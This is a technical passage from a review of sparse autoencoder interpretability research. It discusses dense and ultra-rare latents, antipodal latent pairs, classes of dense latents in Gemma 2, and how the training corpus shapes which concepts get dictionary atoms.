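The TopK SAE had several times as many latents with firing frequencies above 1% as the Gated and standard SAEs, even at $k = 20$, where its L0 was little more than half of theirs. Cunningham and Conerly wrote that TopK and Gated SAEs both have more dense latents than standard SAEs, but for the Gated SAE this is true only at the lower threshold. Above 1%, the Gated SAE had 8 and the standard SAE had 13.

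The standard SAE's counts also show that it distributes its activity differently. Latent frequencies add up to L0, the average number of active latents per token, which is 38 for this SAE. Its 360 most frequent latents can account for at most 13 × 1 + 347 × 0.01, or about 16.5, of those 38. The rest must come from latents that each fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, so there must be at least 21,500 of them.

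The densest latents made more sense at the lower $k$. At $k = 100$, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable. At $k = 20$, in an SAE with 256,000 latents on an 18-layer model, the densest latents didn't look pathological. Cunningham and Conerly concluded that researchers should aim for sparser SAEs, and that the tanh penalty might not have been as bad as their colleagues had thought. Anthropic presented both sets of results as preliminary.

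In a larger comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after each of three layers, at several levels of sparsity, and measured how often latents fired over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, although the share of such latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. At a 1% threshold, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. At both thresholds, JumpReLU SAEs had as many frequent latents as TopK SAEs or fewer.

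In every SAE in the comparison, less than 0.06% of latents (at most 78) were active on more than 10% of tokens. If an SAE had 75 such latents, at least 7.5 of them would be active on an average token, out of a total (L0) of less than 100.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found these dense latents less interpretable than others, though they were more interpretable in sparser SAEs. Yet when five people rated randomly chosen latents, the three designs scored about equally. These findings don't conflict, because the 405 latents they rated probably included no dense ones. Even if 0.06% of all latents were dense, a random sample of that size would contain one only about a fifth of the time. An SAE's average interpretability is therefore almost no evidence of how interpretable its most frequent latents are.

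The researchers expected that changing the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of very frequent latents, but they did not test this in that paper. They also warned that the change might make reconstructions worse. Gated SAEs reconstruct less accurately at a given L0, and their accuracy may be close to the best an SAE can achieve without very frequent latents.

The number of very frequent latents depends heavily on the training loss, as newer SAEs show. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It added a penalty on high frequencies to the loss, and an aggressive version of that penalty left no latents with a firing frequency above 10% in a sample of 50,000 sequences. Because the penalty produced this result, it can't be taken as a finding about Gemma 3.

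### Reading a frequency histogram

Designs can change rank when the threshold moves from 10% to 1%, so it helps to look at all the frequencies at once. Researchers usually plot a histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$. A latent at −1 is active on one token in ten, and a latent at −5 on one token in 100,000. The height of a bar shows how many latents have a given frequency, not how much they contribute to L0, because one latent at −1 contributes as much as 10,000 latents at −5.

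Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for the counts as well, because a few dozen dense latents among 131,000 would be invisible on a linear axis. In SAEs with an L0 of about 70, they found a small separate peak at the high-frequency end for JumpReLU and TopK. Gated SAEs instead had a shoulder at frequencies between 1% and 10%, which the other two lacked. A cut-off at 10% counts only the peak, while one at 1% also counts the shoulder.

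The left end of the histogram depends on how much text the researchers sampled. A latent that was never active in the sample has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so they have to drop it or give it a separate bar. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent whose true frequency is one in 10 million has more than a one-in-three chance of never being active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, whether the rarest latents count as dead depends on one or two activations.

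Bricken and colleagues used these histograms as a quick check on training. Ideally, every latent would be either meaningful or completely inactive. One of their SAEs instead had two peaks, one around $10^{-7}$ and one around $10^{-5}$. They called the peak around $10^{-7}$ the "ultralow density cluster" and found almost none of its latents interpretable. They called the other peak, where almost all the latents were interpretable, the "high density cluster", although a latent there is active on only about one token in 100,000, far below the 10% convention for dense latents. In SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the two peaks often overlapped, but the researchers could still separate them by also looking at each latent's encoder offset and the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

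### Dead latents and the ultra-low-frequency cluster

A latent dies during training if its encoder value falls below zero on every token. An inactive ReLU latent has no effect on the reconstruction and receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on factors including the learning rate, the length of training and redundancy in the data, which can come from taking too many tokens from the same text.

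Their remedy was to resample, at four points in training, the latents that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, chosen with probability proportional to the square of the loss. They also gave each latent a small encoder vector so that it would start out only weakly active.

Resampling misses most of the ultra-low-frequency latents. Each training step used 8,192 activation vectors, so 12,500 steps cover about 100 million vectors. A latent with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ would be active about ten times over those steps, so it would not count as dead. It would also change very slowly, because it would receive a gradient only about once every 1,200 steps.

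Neel Nanda found the same cluster when he repeated the work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. None of its latents were completely dead, but about 60% had a frequency below $10^{-4}$, compared with 7% in the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues. He could not interpret the rare latents, and removing them reduced the share of the layer's effect on the model's loss that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%.

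The encoder vectors of these rare latents almost all pointed in nearly the same direction, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents were active together. Their decoder vectors had no such common direction, so latents that responded to nearly the same inputs added unrelated vectors to the reconstruction. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, had nearly the same average encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. Nanda took this as evidence that the direction reflected something true of the model. He then trained an SAE whose weights he kept perpendicular to that direction, but a new cluster formed along a different direction.

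A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were dying slowly. If training makes a latent active as rarely as possible, its encoder vector should move towards a direction that leaves nearly all the data on the inactive side. All dying latents would move towards the same direction, or towards the next best one if that direction were ruled out. Bricken and colleagues observed that longer training killed more of the ultra-low-frequency latents, which fits this explanation. Nanda's observation that the rare latents became more frequent late in training fits less well, but his frequencies are weak evidence either way, because he was repeatedly resetting latents with frequencies below $10^{-5}$ and reported a bug in how he fixed the length of the decoder vectors.

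In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan of Anthropic proposed a more specific cause. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ before encoding, so its input from each of these neurons is a nearly constant, nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign makes this input's contribution negative on every token, which has the same effect as lowering the encoder offset. When a latent has no useful decoder direction, each gradient it receives makes it less active, both by lowering its actual offset and by increasing the size of these weights. Ordinary latents have similar weights on the same neurons, but also have large weights on others.

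On this account, the L1 penalty suppresses the latents before they learn to represent anything useful. The shared direction reflects the fact that some of the model's neurons barely vary, but the latents along it don't represent a concept. As with the 25 overused word-vector atoms, agreement between runs with different random starts can't rule out an artifact.

Later methods have greatly reduced the number of dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few in either JumpReLU or TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B without resampling, although the TopK SAEs used AuxK, an extra loss term that trains long-inactive latents to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. Gated SAEs with the original L1 loss had about 40% dead latents at one layer despite resampling. A revised L1 penalty, which multiplies each coefficient by the length of its decoder vector, made resampling unnecessary for these SAEs.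 Because the revised penalty still depends on coefficient size, penalizing size alone can't explain the high death rate.

A low count of dead latents doesn't prove that the ultra-low-frequency cluster is gone. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare latents had frequencies between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$, hundreds of times above the cut-off that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used for dead latents, so these would have counted as alive. There is some evidence against a large cluster in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where McDougall and colleagues found that rarer latents were slightly more interpretable than frequent ones. A large cluster of meaningless rare latents should have produced the opposite pattern, unless its latents were active too rarely to provide enough examples for scoring.

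## Whether very frequent atoms are noise or real features of the model

Removing the ultra-low-frequency latents barely affects an SAE's performance, and nobody has found a meaning for them. Dense latents are harder to dismiss as noise, because several of them reappear whenever someone trains a new SAE on the same model. One explanation is that imperfect training causes much of this activity. The other is that a model keeps some information about nearly every token, such as its position in the text, so a dictionary needs atoms that are active nearly everywhere to reconstruct the model's vectors well.

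### The dense latents that recur in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues found early evidence for both accounts. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small in several ways, such as with different numbers of latents, and examined the densest latents by hand. The same two latents were always the densest. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. The other was active on about 35% and became more active towards the beginning, except at the very first position. The first-position latent came next, at about 30%, and the "repetition" latent was a little further down, at about 20%.

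A latent that appears in SAEs of different sizes is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and a language model can plausibly use a token's position in the text. Gao and colleagues also thought TopK was probably cutting off the weaker values of the two position latents. If so, the figures of 40% and 35% partly depend on how often other latents had larger values, and the underlying signal extends to more tokens.

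Often, though, some of the ten densest latents had an opposite, a second latent whose decoder vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity close to −1). The first-position and repetition latents always seemed to have one. The less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these opposites are symptoms of "optimization failure", in which the denser latent is active on tokens where it should be inactive and its opposite cancels the excess.

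They also found settings that fill a dictionary with dense latents. An SAE can reconstruct its input by learning the $k$ directions along which the vectors vary most and using all of them on every token, much as principal component analysis would. This strategy becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the number of entries in the input vector, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where the latents were also noticeably less interpretable. The number of dense latents therefore depends partly on the settings, even if some of them reflect the model.

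### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

To measure how common such pairs are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. If $e_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. Take two latents in two dimensions with encoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (−0.96, 0.28). Both cosine similarities are −0.96, so the score is 0.92. If the encoder vectors were at right angles, this pair would score 0 however opposite the decoder vectors were. Two near-copies of one latent would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that the highest scores came only from latents with opposite vectors.

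Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and at several layers. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan had reported nearly antipodal pairs in a 2025 workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, before they joined Sun in the larger study.

If the optimization-failure conjecture is right, both latents in a pair must be active on the same token, since an inactive latent can't cancel the other. But Sun and colleagues had reported in their own workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active at the same time. Each latent in such a pair covers one side of the same line.

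*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed that a perfectly trained dictionary would also use pairs of opposite latents. Suppose the model's vectors vary along a single line, and their position on it is 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. Coefficients can't be negative, so a single latent needs the SAE's offset to be at 0, and its average coefficient is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1. With the offset at 1, one latent can represent the step up to 2 and an opposite latent the step down to 0. Each is active on 30% of tokens with a coefficient of 1, so their coefficients add up to 0.6 on average, which gives the pair a lower L1 penalty than the single latent.

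A sparse variable, by contrast, needs only one latent. If the amount is 0 on 70% of tokens, 1 on 20% and 2 on 10%, a single latent has an average coefficient of 0.4, while a pair around an offset of 1 has an average total of 0.8. When the penalty is small, the average total coefficient is the average distance between the data and the offset, which is lowest when the offset is the median. If more than half of all tokens share the lowest value, that value is the median and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum needs two. Dorrell proved that it never needs more than two, even if some tokens form a distant cluster, and confirmed the switch from one latent to two in simulations. The theory also implies that neither latent of a pair should be active on more than half of all tokens, which agrees with the range of 10% to 50% that researchers usually report for dense latents.

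Dorrell's proof assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, whereas Sun and colleagues studied TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A similar incentive probably exists under an L0 penalty. With that penalty, a component is worth encoding only if it is larger than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the best offset is the one with the most tokens within $\sqrt{\lambda}$ of it. For a bell-shaped variable, that offset is in the middle, and the tokens farther out on each side need latents with opposite directions.

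This argument weakens the idea that pairs in general come from poor optimization. It also means that the number of dense latents can be twice the number of dense directions in the model, because an SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs two atoms to represent one line in the model. It may also explain why one latent in a pair often looks meaningless. For example, highly repetitive texts are easy to recognise, but a random selection of texts with little repetition has no obvious theme.

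The first-position latent fits Dorrell's account poorly. Very few tokens are in first position, so a variable that marked only this position would need just one latent. Interference and cancellation are still a reasonable explanation for the latent's weak activity elsewhere and for its opposite, unless the same direction also represents something about later tokens.

### Removing the dense directions and training again

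A pair could be the best way to encode a dense line and still tell us little about where the line comes from. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents depend on the model's activations or would arise from SAE training anyway. They used layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and went through these steps:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and identified the latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens.
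2. They took the subspace that these dense latents span and set the activations to zero within it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this replaces each vector $x$ with $x - QQ^\top x$.
3. They trained a new SAE on the altered activations.
4. For comparison, they chose an equal number of non-dense latents, removed the subspace of those latents from the original activations, and trained a third SAE.

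Sun and colleagues ran the experiment with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the comparison SAE. They describe the number as virtually none, but they show the result in a histogram and don't give counts.

The result is strong evidence against one version of the noise account, in which a TopK SAE uses dense latents as filler because it must activate $k$ latents on every token, even when too few others are useful. The retrained SAE had the same constraint but learned hardly any new dense latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. In this experiment's SAEs, their number settled within about 100,000 steps and then stayed roughly constant.

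The comparison matches the number of latents but not the amount of activity removed. Dense latents are active on many more tokens, so their subspace probably contains much more of the variance in the activations. A stricter comparison would remove non-dense directions with the same total variance. The experiment also can't show that the model uses the dense subspace. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2 a single direction can carry nearly all the variance in the activations while the atoms that represent it change from run to run.

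### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues studied what the dense latents do in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They used automated tests with illustrative cut-offs to sort the latents into six classes.

| Class | Measurement | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
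| Context-binding | Share of changed judgements that go in the intended direction under steering | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector's length in the ten directions that least affect token scores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Tokens with the same first letter among the 100 that the latent raises or lowers most | At least 90 |
| Meaningful-word | AUC for predicting the latent's activity from the part of speech | Above 0.75 |
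| First principal component | Cosine similarity with that component | Above 0.75 |

**Position.** Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far each activation vector extends along a latent's decoder vector. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this amount and the token's distance from a boundary. The correlation is 1 if one always rises with the other, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if their ranks are unrelated. Latents that track the start of the text occur throughout the model, while those that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10. One paragraph latent kept its pattern when extra line breaks were inserted for formatting, so it seems to respond to real paragraph boundaries. Position latents are the best replicated class, since Gao and colleagues also found them in a different model with a different kind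 of SAE. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent can pass the test and still respond mostly to something else.

The context-binding class includes atoms 7541 and 2009, whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In the steering test, Gemma continued a text of at least 400 tokens three times, once unsteered and once steered towards each latent of a pair. To steer it, Sun and colleagues removed the pair's existing contribution and then added the chosen latent at twice its earlier strength in that text. The language-model judge assessed all three continuations, and the score is the share of changed judgements that moved in the intended direction. One pair in layer 13 scored 81.5%, and one in layer 12 scored 76.5%. Luck is a poor explanation for these scores, because the researchers considered only pairs with at least 40 changes, and a pair with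 40 changes would reach 75% only about once in a thousand tries if right and wrong changes were equally likely. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge was undecided in 2.4% to 5.1% of cases with passages from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% with passages from other texts.

**Nullspace.** The unembedding matrix turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and some directions in that vector barely affect the scores. Sun and colleagues measured the fraction of each latent's encoder vector that lies in the ten weakest of these directions. A random vector would have about 7% of its length there. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 exceeded 20%, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of the dense latents at that layer. The tokens these latents promote are mostly rare in the training data, so a label based on promoted tokens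 would be nonsense.

A direction that barely affects the scores can still control how confident the model is, because Gemma rescales its vector to a standard size before computing the scores. Suppose a vector has a part of length 3 that affects the scores and a perpendicular part of length 4 that doesn't. Its total length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the other part, the useful part would have length 1, so the scores would differ more and the predictions would be sharper. Sun and colleagues removed the information along nullspace latents and measured the change in entropy, which is high when the predictions are spread over many tokens. Some of these latents changed it much more than 50 random latents did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the pair that contains this latent lowered the entropy, and the effect became much smaller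 when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed. This is the best evidence in the paper that a dense latent takes part in a specific computation, but it applies only to some nullspace latents, since others had almost no effect on entropy.

Some latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. The test found 114 of them at layer 25, including 21 dense latents, which made up 20% of the dense latents at that layer. Latent 15287, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with *R*. A latent for tokens that begin with *br* is active on only 0.6%. Rare and dense latents therefore have the same kind of effect here, and the 10% cutoff between them is arbitrary. The test uses only the SAE's decoder vectors and the unembedding matrix, so the choice of text examples can't distort it. Layer 25 is the last layer, so a latent's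 effect on the scores is close to its complete effect.

**Meaningful words.** Many dense latents in early layers respond to meaningful words (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Sun and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English tagged by part of speech. The AUC, a measure of prediction quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was about 0.8 for many of these latents. That would result if 80% of the tokens that activate a latent were meaningful words and 80% of the remaining tokens were not. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers chose this broad group after narrower ones, such as verbs, had predicted the activity less well. In one pair from layer 2, one latent responds to words with a lot of content and the other to proper nouns and words such as *the* and *in*. The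 second group is an unlikely concept by itself, but it makes sense as the opposite end of a line from the first.

**First principal component.** In each SAE, one antipodal pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size didn't remove these latents or produce many more. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of the top five components, so the dictionary isn't simply the principal-component solution that Gao and colleagues found at high $k$. This class describes a latent's geometry but not its function, since its members aren't readily interpretable.

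### What the classes leave unexplained

At layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet classes together cover up to 60% of the dense latents. Over the whole model, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of them, and they don't claim that the rest are meaningful. They did most of this work on one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer.

Some of the remaining latents could be mixtures. Suppose a hundred rare features, each active on a different 0.2% of tokens, share a small common component. A single latent for that component would be active on 20% of tokens, although the model might never use the component by itself. Removing this direction and retraining would prevent the latent from returning, just as it would for a true dense feature, so the retraining experiment can't distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues name this as an open problem.

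Dense latents also tend to get low interpretability scores, which is some evidence that they are noise. EleutherAI, a research group, had a language model write explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs and use them to distinguish 100 sequences that activate a latent from 100 that don't. The latents with low scores were active more often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that dense latents are harder to interpret. But a low score shows only that one short description doesn't fit sequences from many texts. If atom 7541 really stands for whatever a text is currently about, its score has to be low, because the subject differs between texts.

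Sun and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on penalizing high frequency. A commenter discussing one such penalty under the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* left open whether dense features call for better interpretation or better training.

### A stable subspace with unstable atoms

Sun and colleagues reported in their workshop paper that SAEs with different random initializations find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This difference matters for anyone who wants to label a dense latent.

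Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions, and an SAE's atoms lie at 45° to them. If both directions are sparse, a typical token has amounts such as (1, 0) along them. Representing it takes one atom if the atoms align with the true directions, but two, with coefficients of about 0.7 each, if they are rotated. A sparsity rule therefore favours the true directions. If both directions are dense, a typical token has amounts such as (1, 0.8) and needs two atoms either way, so an L0 or TopK rule does little to favour the true directions. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may therefore span the model's true dense directions without lining up with them. They suspect this is why the same latents often correlate with both full stops and line breaks.

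Gao and colleagues, on the other hand, kept finding the same individual latents in GPT-2 small. The two results are compatible if those latents behaved alike without having exactly the same directions. Gao and colleagues identified latents by reading their activations, and a latent that has turned slightly towards another direction can still look like a position latent.

A dense latent's failure to recur across training runs is weak evidence that it is noise, because individual latents of all kinds vary between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a part of the Llama 3 8B model from different random starts, shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that don't recur individually are concentrated in subspaces that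 do, and attributed much of the variation to an arbitrary choice of directions within a shared region. The unstable latents in that paper were mostly rare and had little effect on the model's predictions, so instability isn't specific to dense latents.

A recurring subspace isn't proof of a feature either, as the overused word-vector atoms and Nanda's ultra-low-frequency latents showed. Comparing layers gives somewhat better evidence, because each Gemma Scope layer has its own SAE. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers, using latents active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed from both. For 100 random non-dense latents per layer, the typical angle was close to 90°, meaning almost no overlap. A direction that the model maintains over many layers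 should produce this pattern, since each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it.

The workshop paper reports that the dense latents are also unusually similar to the SAE's offset. Real dense features should show some of this similarity, because the offset has to supply the typical value along each dense feature's direction and so should have a component in that direction. The similarity therefore doesn't establish that the latents are artifacts that merely correct the offset.

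### Dense atoms in other dictionaries

If density comes from the model and the pairs come from the SAE, a different kind of dictionary should contain dense atoms but no pairs. In April 2025, Chen and Batson of Anthropic described such a case in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Anthropic's Haiku model. A transcoder predicts what the model's feedforward layers will add to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing the vector it receives as an SAE does.

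Chen and Batson had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features. Many of these concerned syntax or tokenization, such as content words, commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end. They were surprised to find interpretable dense features, because a dictionary with 30 million features has ample room to split a broad feature into narrower ones. Finding them anyway led Chen and Batson to suspect that all ten have some interpretable role.

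Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs. The features for likely and unlikely sentence endings are the closest to opposites in meaning, but their similarity was only −0.14. The features for content words, line breaks and commas had similarities of around 0.5. They point out that transcoder features describe changes that the model makes, so there is no reason to expect these features to mirror the pairs that an SAE uses to cover a line. The note fits the view that pairs come from how the SAE encodes, but it is a preliminary report on ten features, and its labels are the researchers' best attempts at interpretation.

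More recent work supports a real dense component but casts doubt on the atoms that represent it. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues placed a 24-dimensional linear channel beside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so that dense content could bypass the sparse latents. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The drop is evidence against most dense latents being by-products of the sparsity rule, because a channel for 24 directions should not have made so many by-products unnecessary.

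The content of this channel lay mainly in the top principal components and in a few unusually large entries of the vector. Removing it from the model's activations multiplied the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.8. Without the channel's content, the accuracy of a test that identifies the topic of exam questions also fell from 98.7% to chance.

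The factor of 7.5 probably overstates how much information the channel contains. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats. A model of this size usually has a cross-entropy above 2 nats on ordinary text, and multiplying that by 7.5 gives more than 15. The damaged model would be doing worse than a uniform guess, which requires confident wrong predictions. Later layers were probably receiving vectors unlike any in training, as well as missing some information. The large gap between two nearly identical subspaces also suggests that small differences in what researchers remove can have large effects.

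Deng and colleagues found that sparse latents contain the same dense content in many overlapping copies. Removing the 787 sparse latents most aligned with the channel multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.9, and removing 2,048 topic-related latents left the topic test almost unchanged. A dictionary with no dense latents may therefore still contain the dense component, spread over hundreds of latents that each look sparse.

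## How an uneven corpus shapes the dictionary

Many dense latents reflect things that nearly every text has, such as positions. Other latents depend on what the training corpus contains. The dictionary may have extra latents for material that is overrepresented in the corpus and none for material that is underrepresented.

### Why common material gets atoms

The training loss is an average over tokens, so an atom is worth what it saves on the tokens where it is active, multiplied by the share of such tokens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a model of how an SAE allocates its latents. Suppose that feature $i$ of the language model is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and that $L_i(n)$ is the average loss it causes on those tokens when the SAE has $n$ latents for it. If the features are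 perpendicular and each latent serves only one feature, an SAE with $N$ latents has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \quad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The first latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the loss by

$$p_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = L_i(0) - L_i(1).$$

Here $g_i$ is the net gain when the latent is active, meaning the reduction in squared error minus the sparsity penalty. For a feature of constant size $a$ and an L0 penalty, it is $a^2 - \lambda$. Michaud and colleagues set every feature's size to 1, so a latent lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average, and the best dictionary covers the $N$ most frequent features. In a TopK SAE, a latent's gain has to exceed that of the latent it displaces.

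Suppose a corpus of a billion tokens contains 5,000 copies of a software licence that is 1,000 tokens long. The licence makes up 0.5% of the tokens, so a latent that is active throughout it with a net gain of 0.2 per token is worth 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. A latent for a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 is worth only 0.00002, a fiftieth as much, even if its net gain per token is 2, ten times larger. If the corpus contained only one copy of the licence, the licence latent would be worth about 0.0000002, a hundredth as much as the concept latent.

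This calculation doesn't account for whether the language model uses the feature, and the frequency comes from the text that the SAE's trainers chose. Testing the SAE on held-out text from the same corpus won't reveal the problem, because the same licence appears there at about the same rate.

Common material can also get more than one latent. If a second licence latent adds a gain of 0.01, it is worth 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, still more than twice as much as the first latent for the rare concept. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle, a feature that needs two dimensions. The SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. In one simulation, a single common feature of this type took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them covered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether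 this happens in real models. When they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping.

An uneven corpus can thus cause two different faults, and the second is harder to detect. The first is an atom for over-represented material, which someone can identify by reading its examples and recognising, for instance, licence text. The second is a rare concept that either has no atom, which leaves nothing to inspect, or shares one with related concepts, in which case the atom may look sensible.

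### How rare a concept can be and still get an atom

Michaud and colleagues note that their prediction agrees with evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, whose SAEs represented concepts roughly in order of frequency. Researchers had trained three SAEs on the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each category and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

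Each SAE had a rough frequency threshold above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent, and this threshold was similar for all four categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}.$$

Only about 12 million latents in the largest SAE were live, so its threshold was near one occurrence in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If the rule also holds for much smaller dictionaries, one with 16,384 latents would usually lack a specific latent for anything rarer than about one in 16,000. The concept in the licence example, at one in 100,000, would be much too rare.

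Rarity also affects how much training text an SAE needs. If it needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, doubling the number of features requires about twice as much text. In 50 million tokens, a concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens appears about 500 times, while the licence in the example would fill 250,000 tokens.

Concepts also merge or go missing in the three SAEs. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven more specific latents in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. The reconstruction may still contain the concept as a combination of broader latents, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state"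 together pick out New York City.

The frequency estimates are crude, since a search for the metal *lead* also counts the verb. A more serious problem is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's. A concept rare in one is rare in the other, so its latent could be missing because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text or because the model never learned to represent it distinctly. Separating these explanations requires training SAEs on the same model with different text.

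### The same model with web text and chat text

Researchers compared two SAEs trained on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. One used text from the Pile, a large and varied collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, read the same layer, trained on 400 million tokens and used the same settings. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so both training sets included the markers that separate a user's message from the reply.

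Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chat, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the model's activations and the web SAE 75%. On web text, the web SAE explained 81% and the chat SAE 74%.

The gap between the SAEs was much larger for the direction along which the model's activations differ between requests it tends to refuse and requests it answers. The researchers had already computed this direction without an SAE, by taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. The chat SAE reconstructed it much more accurately, and more than 32 latents from the web SAE were needed to approximate it better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

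The frequency argument predicts this, because requests that a chatbot would refuse are rare in web text, so a latent for them does little to improve reconstruction there. The web SAE still explained 75% of the variance on chat, so that figure alone would have given a researcher little reason to suspect that such an important direction was spread over dozens of atoms.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, Qwen1.5 0.5B before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text, so for this direction the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. This suggests that an SAE's training text can determine whether a concept gets an atom. An obvious remedy is to give rare material a larger share of that text. But the researchers tested only one direction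 in one small model, and because they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Text compared with other training choices

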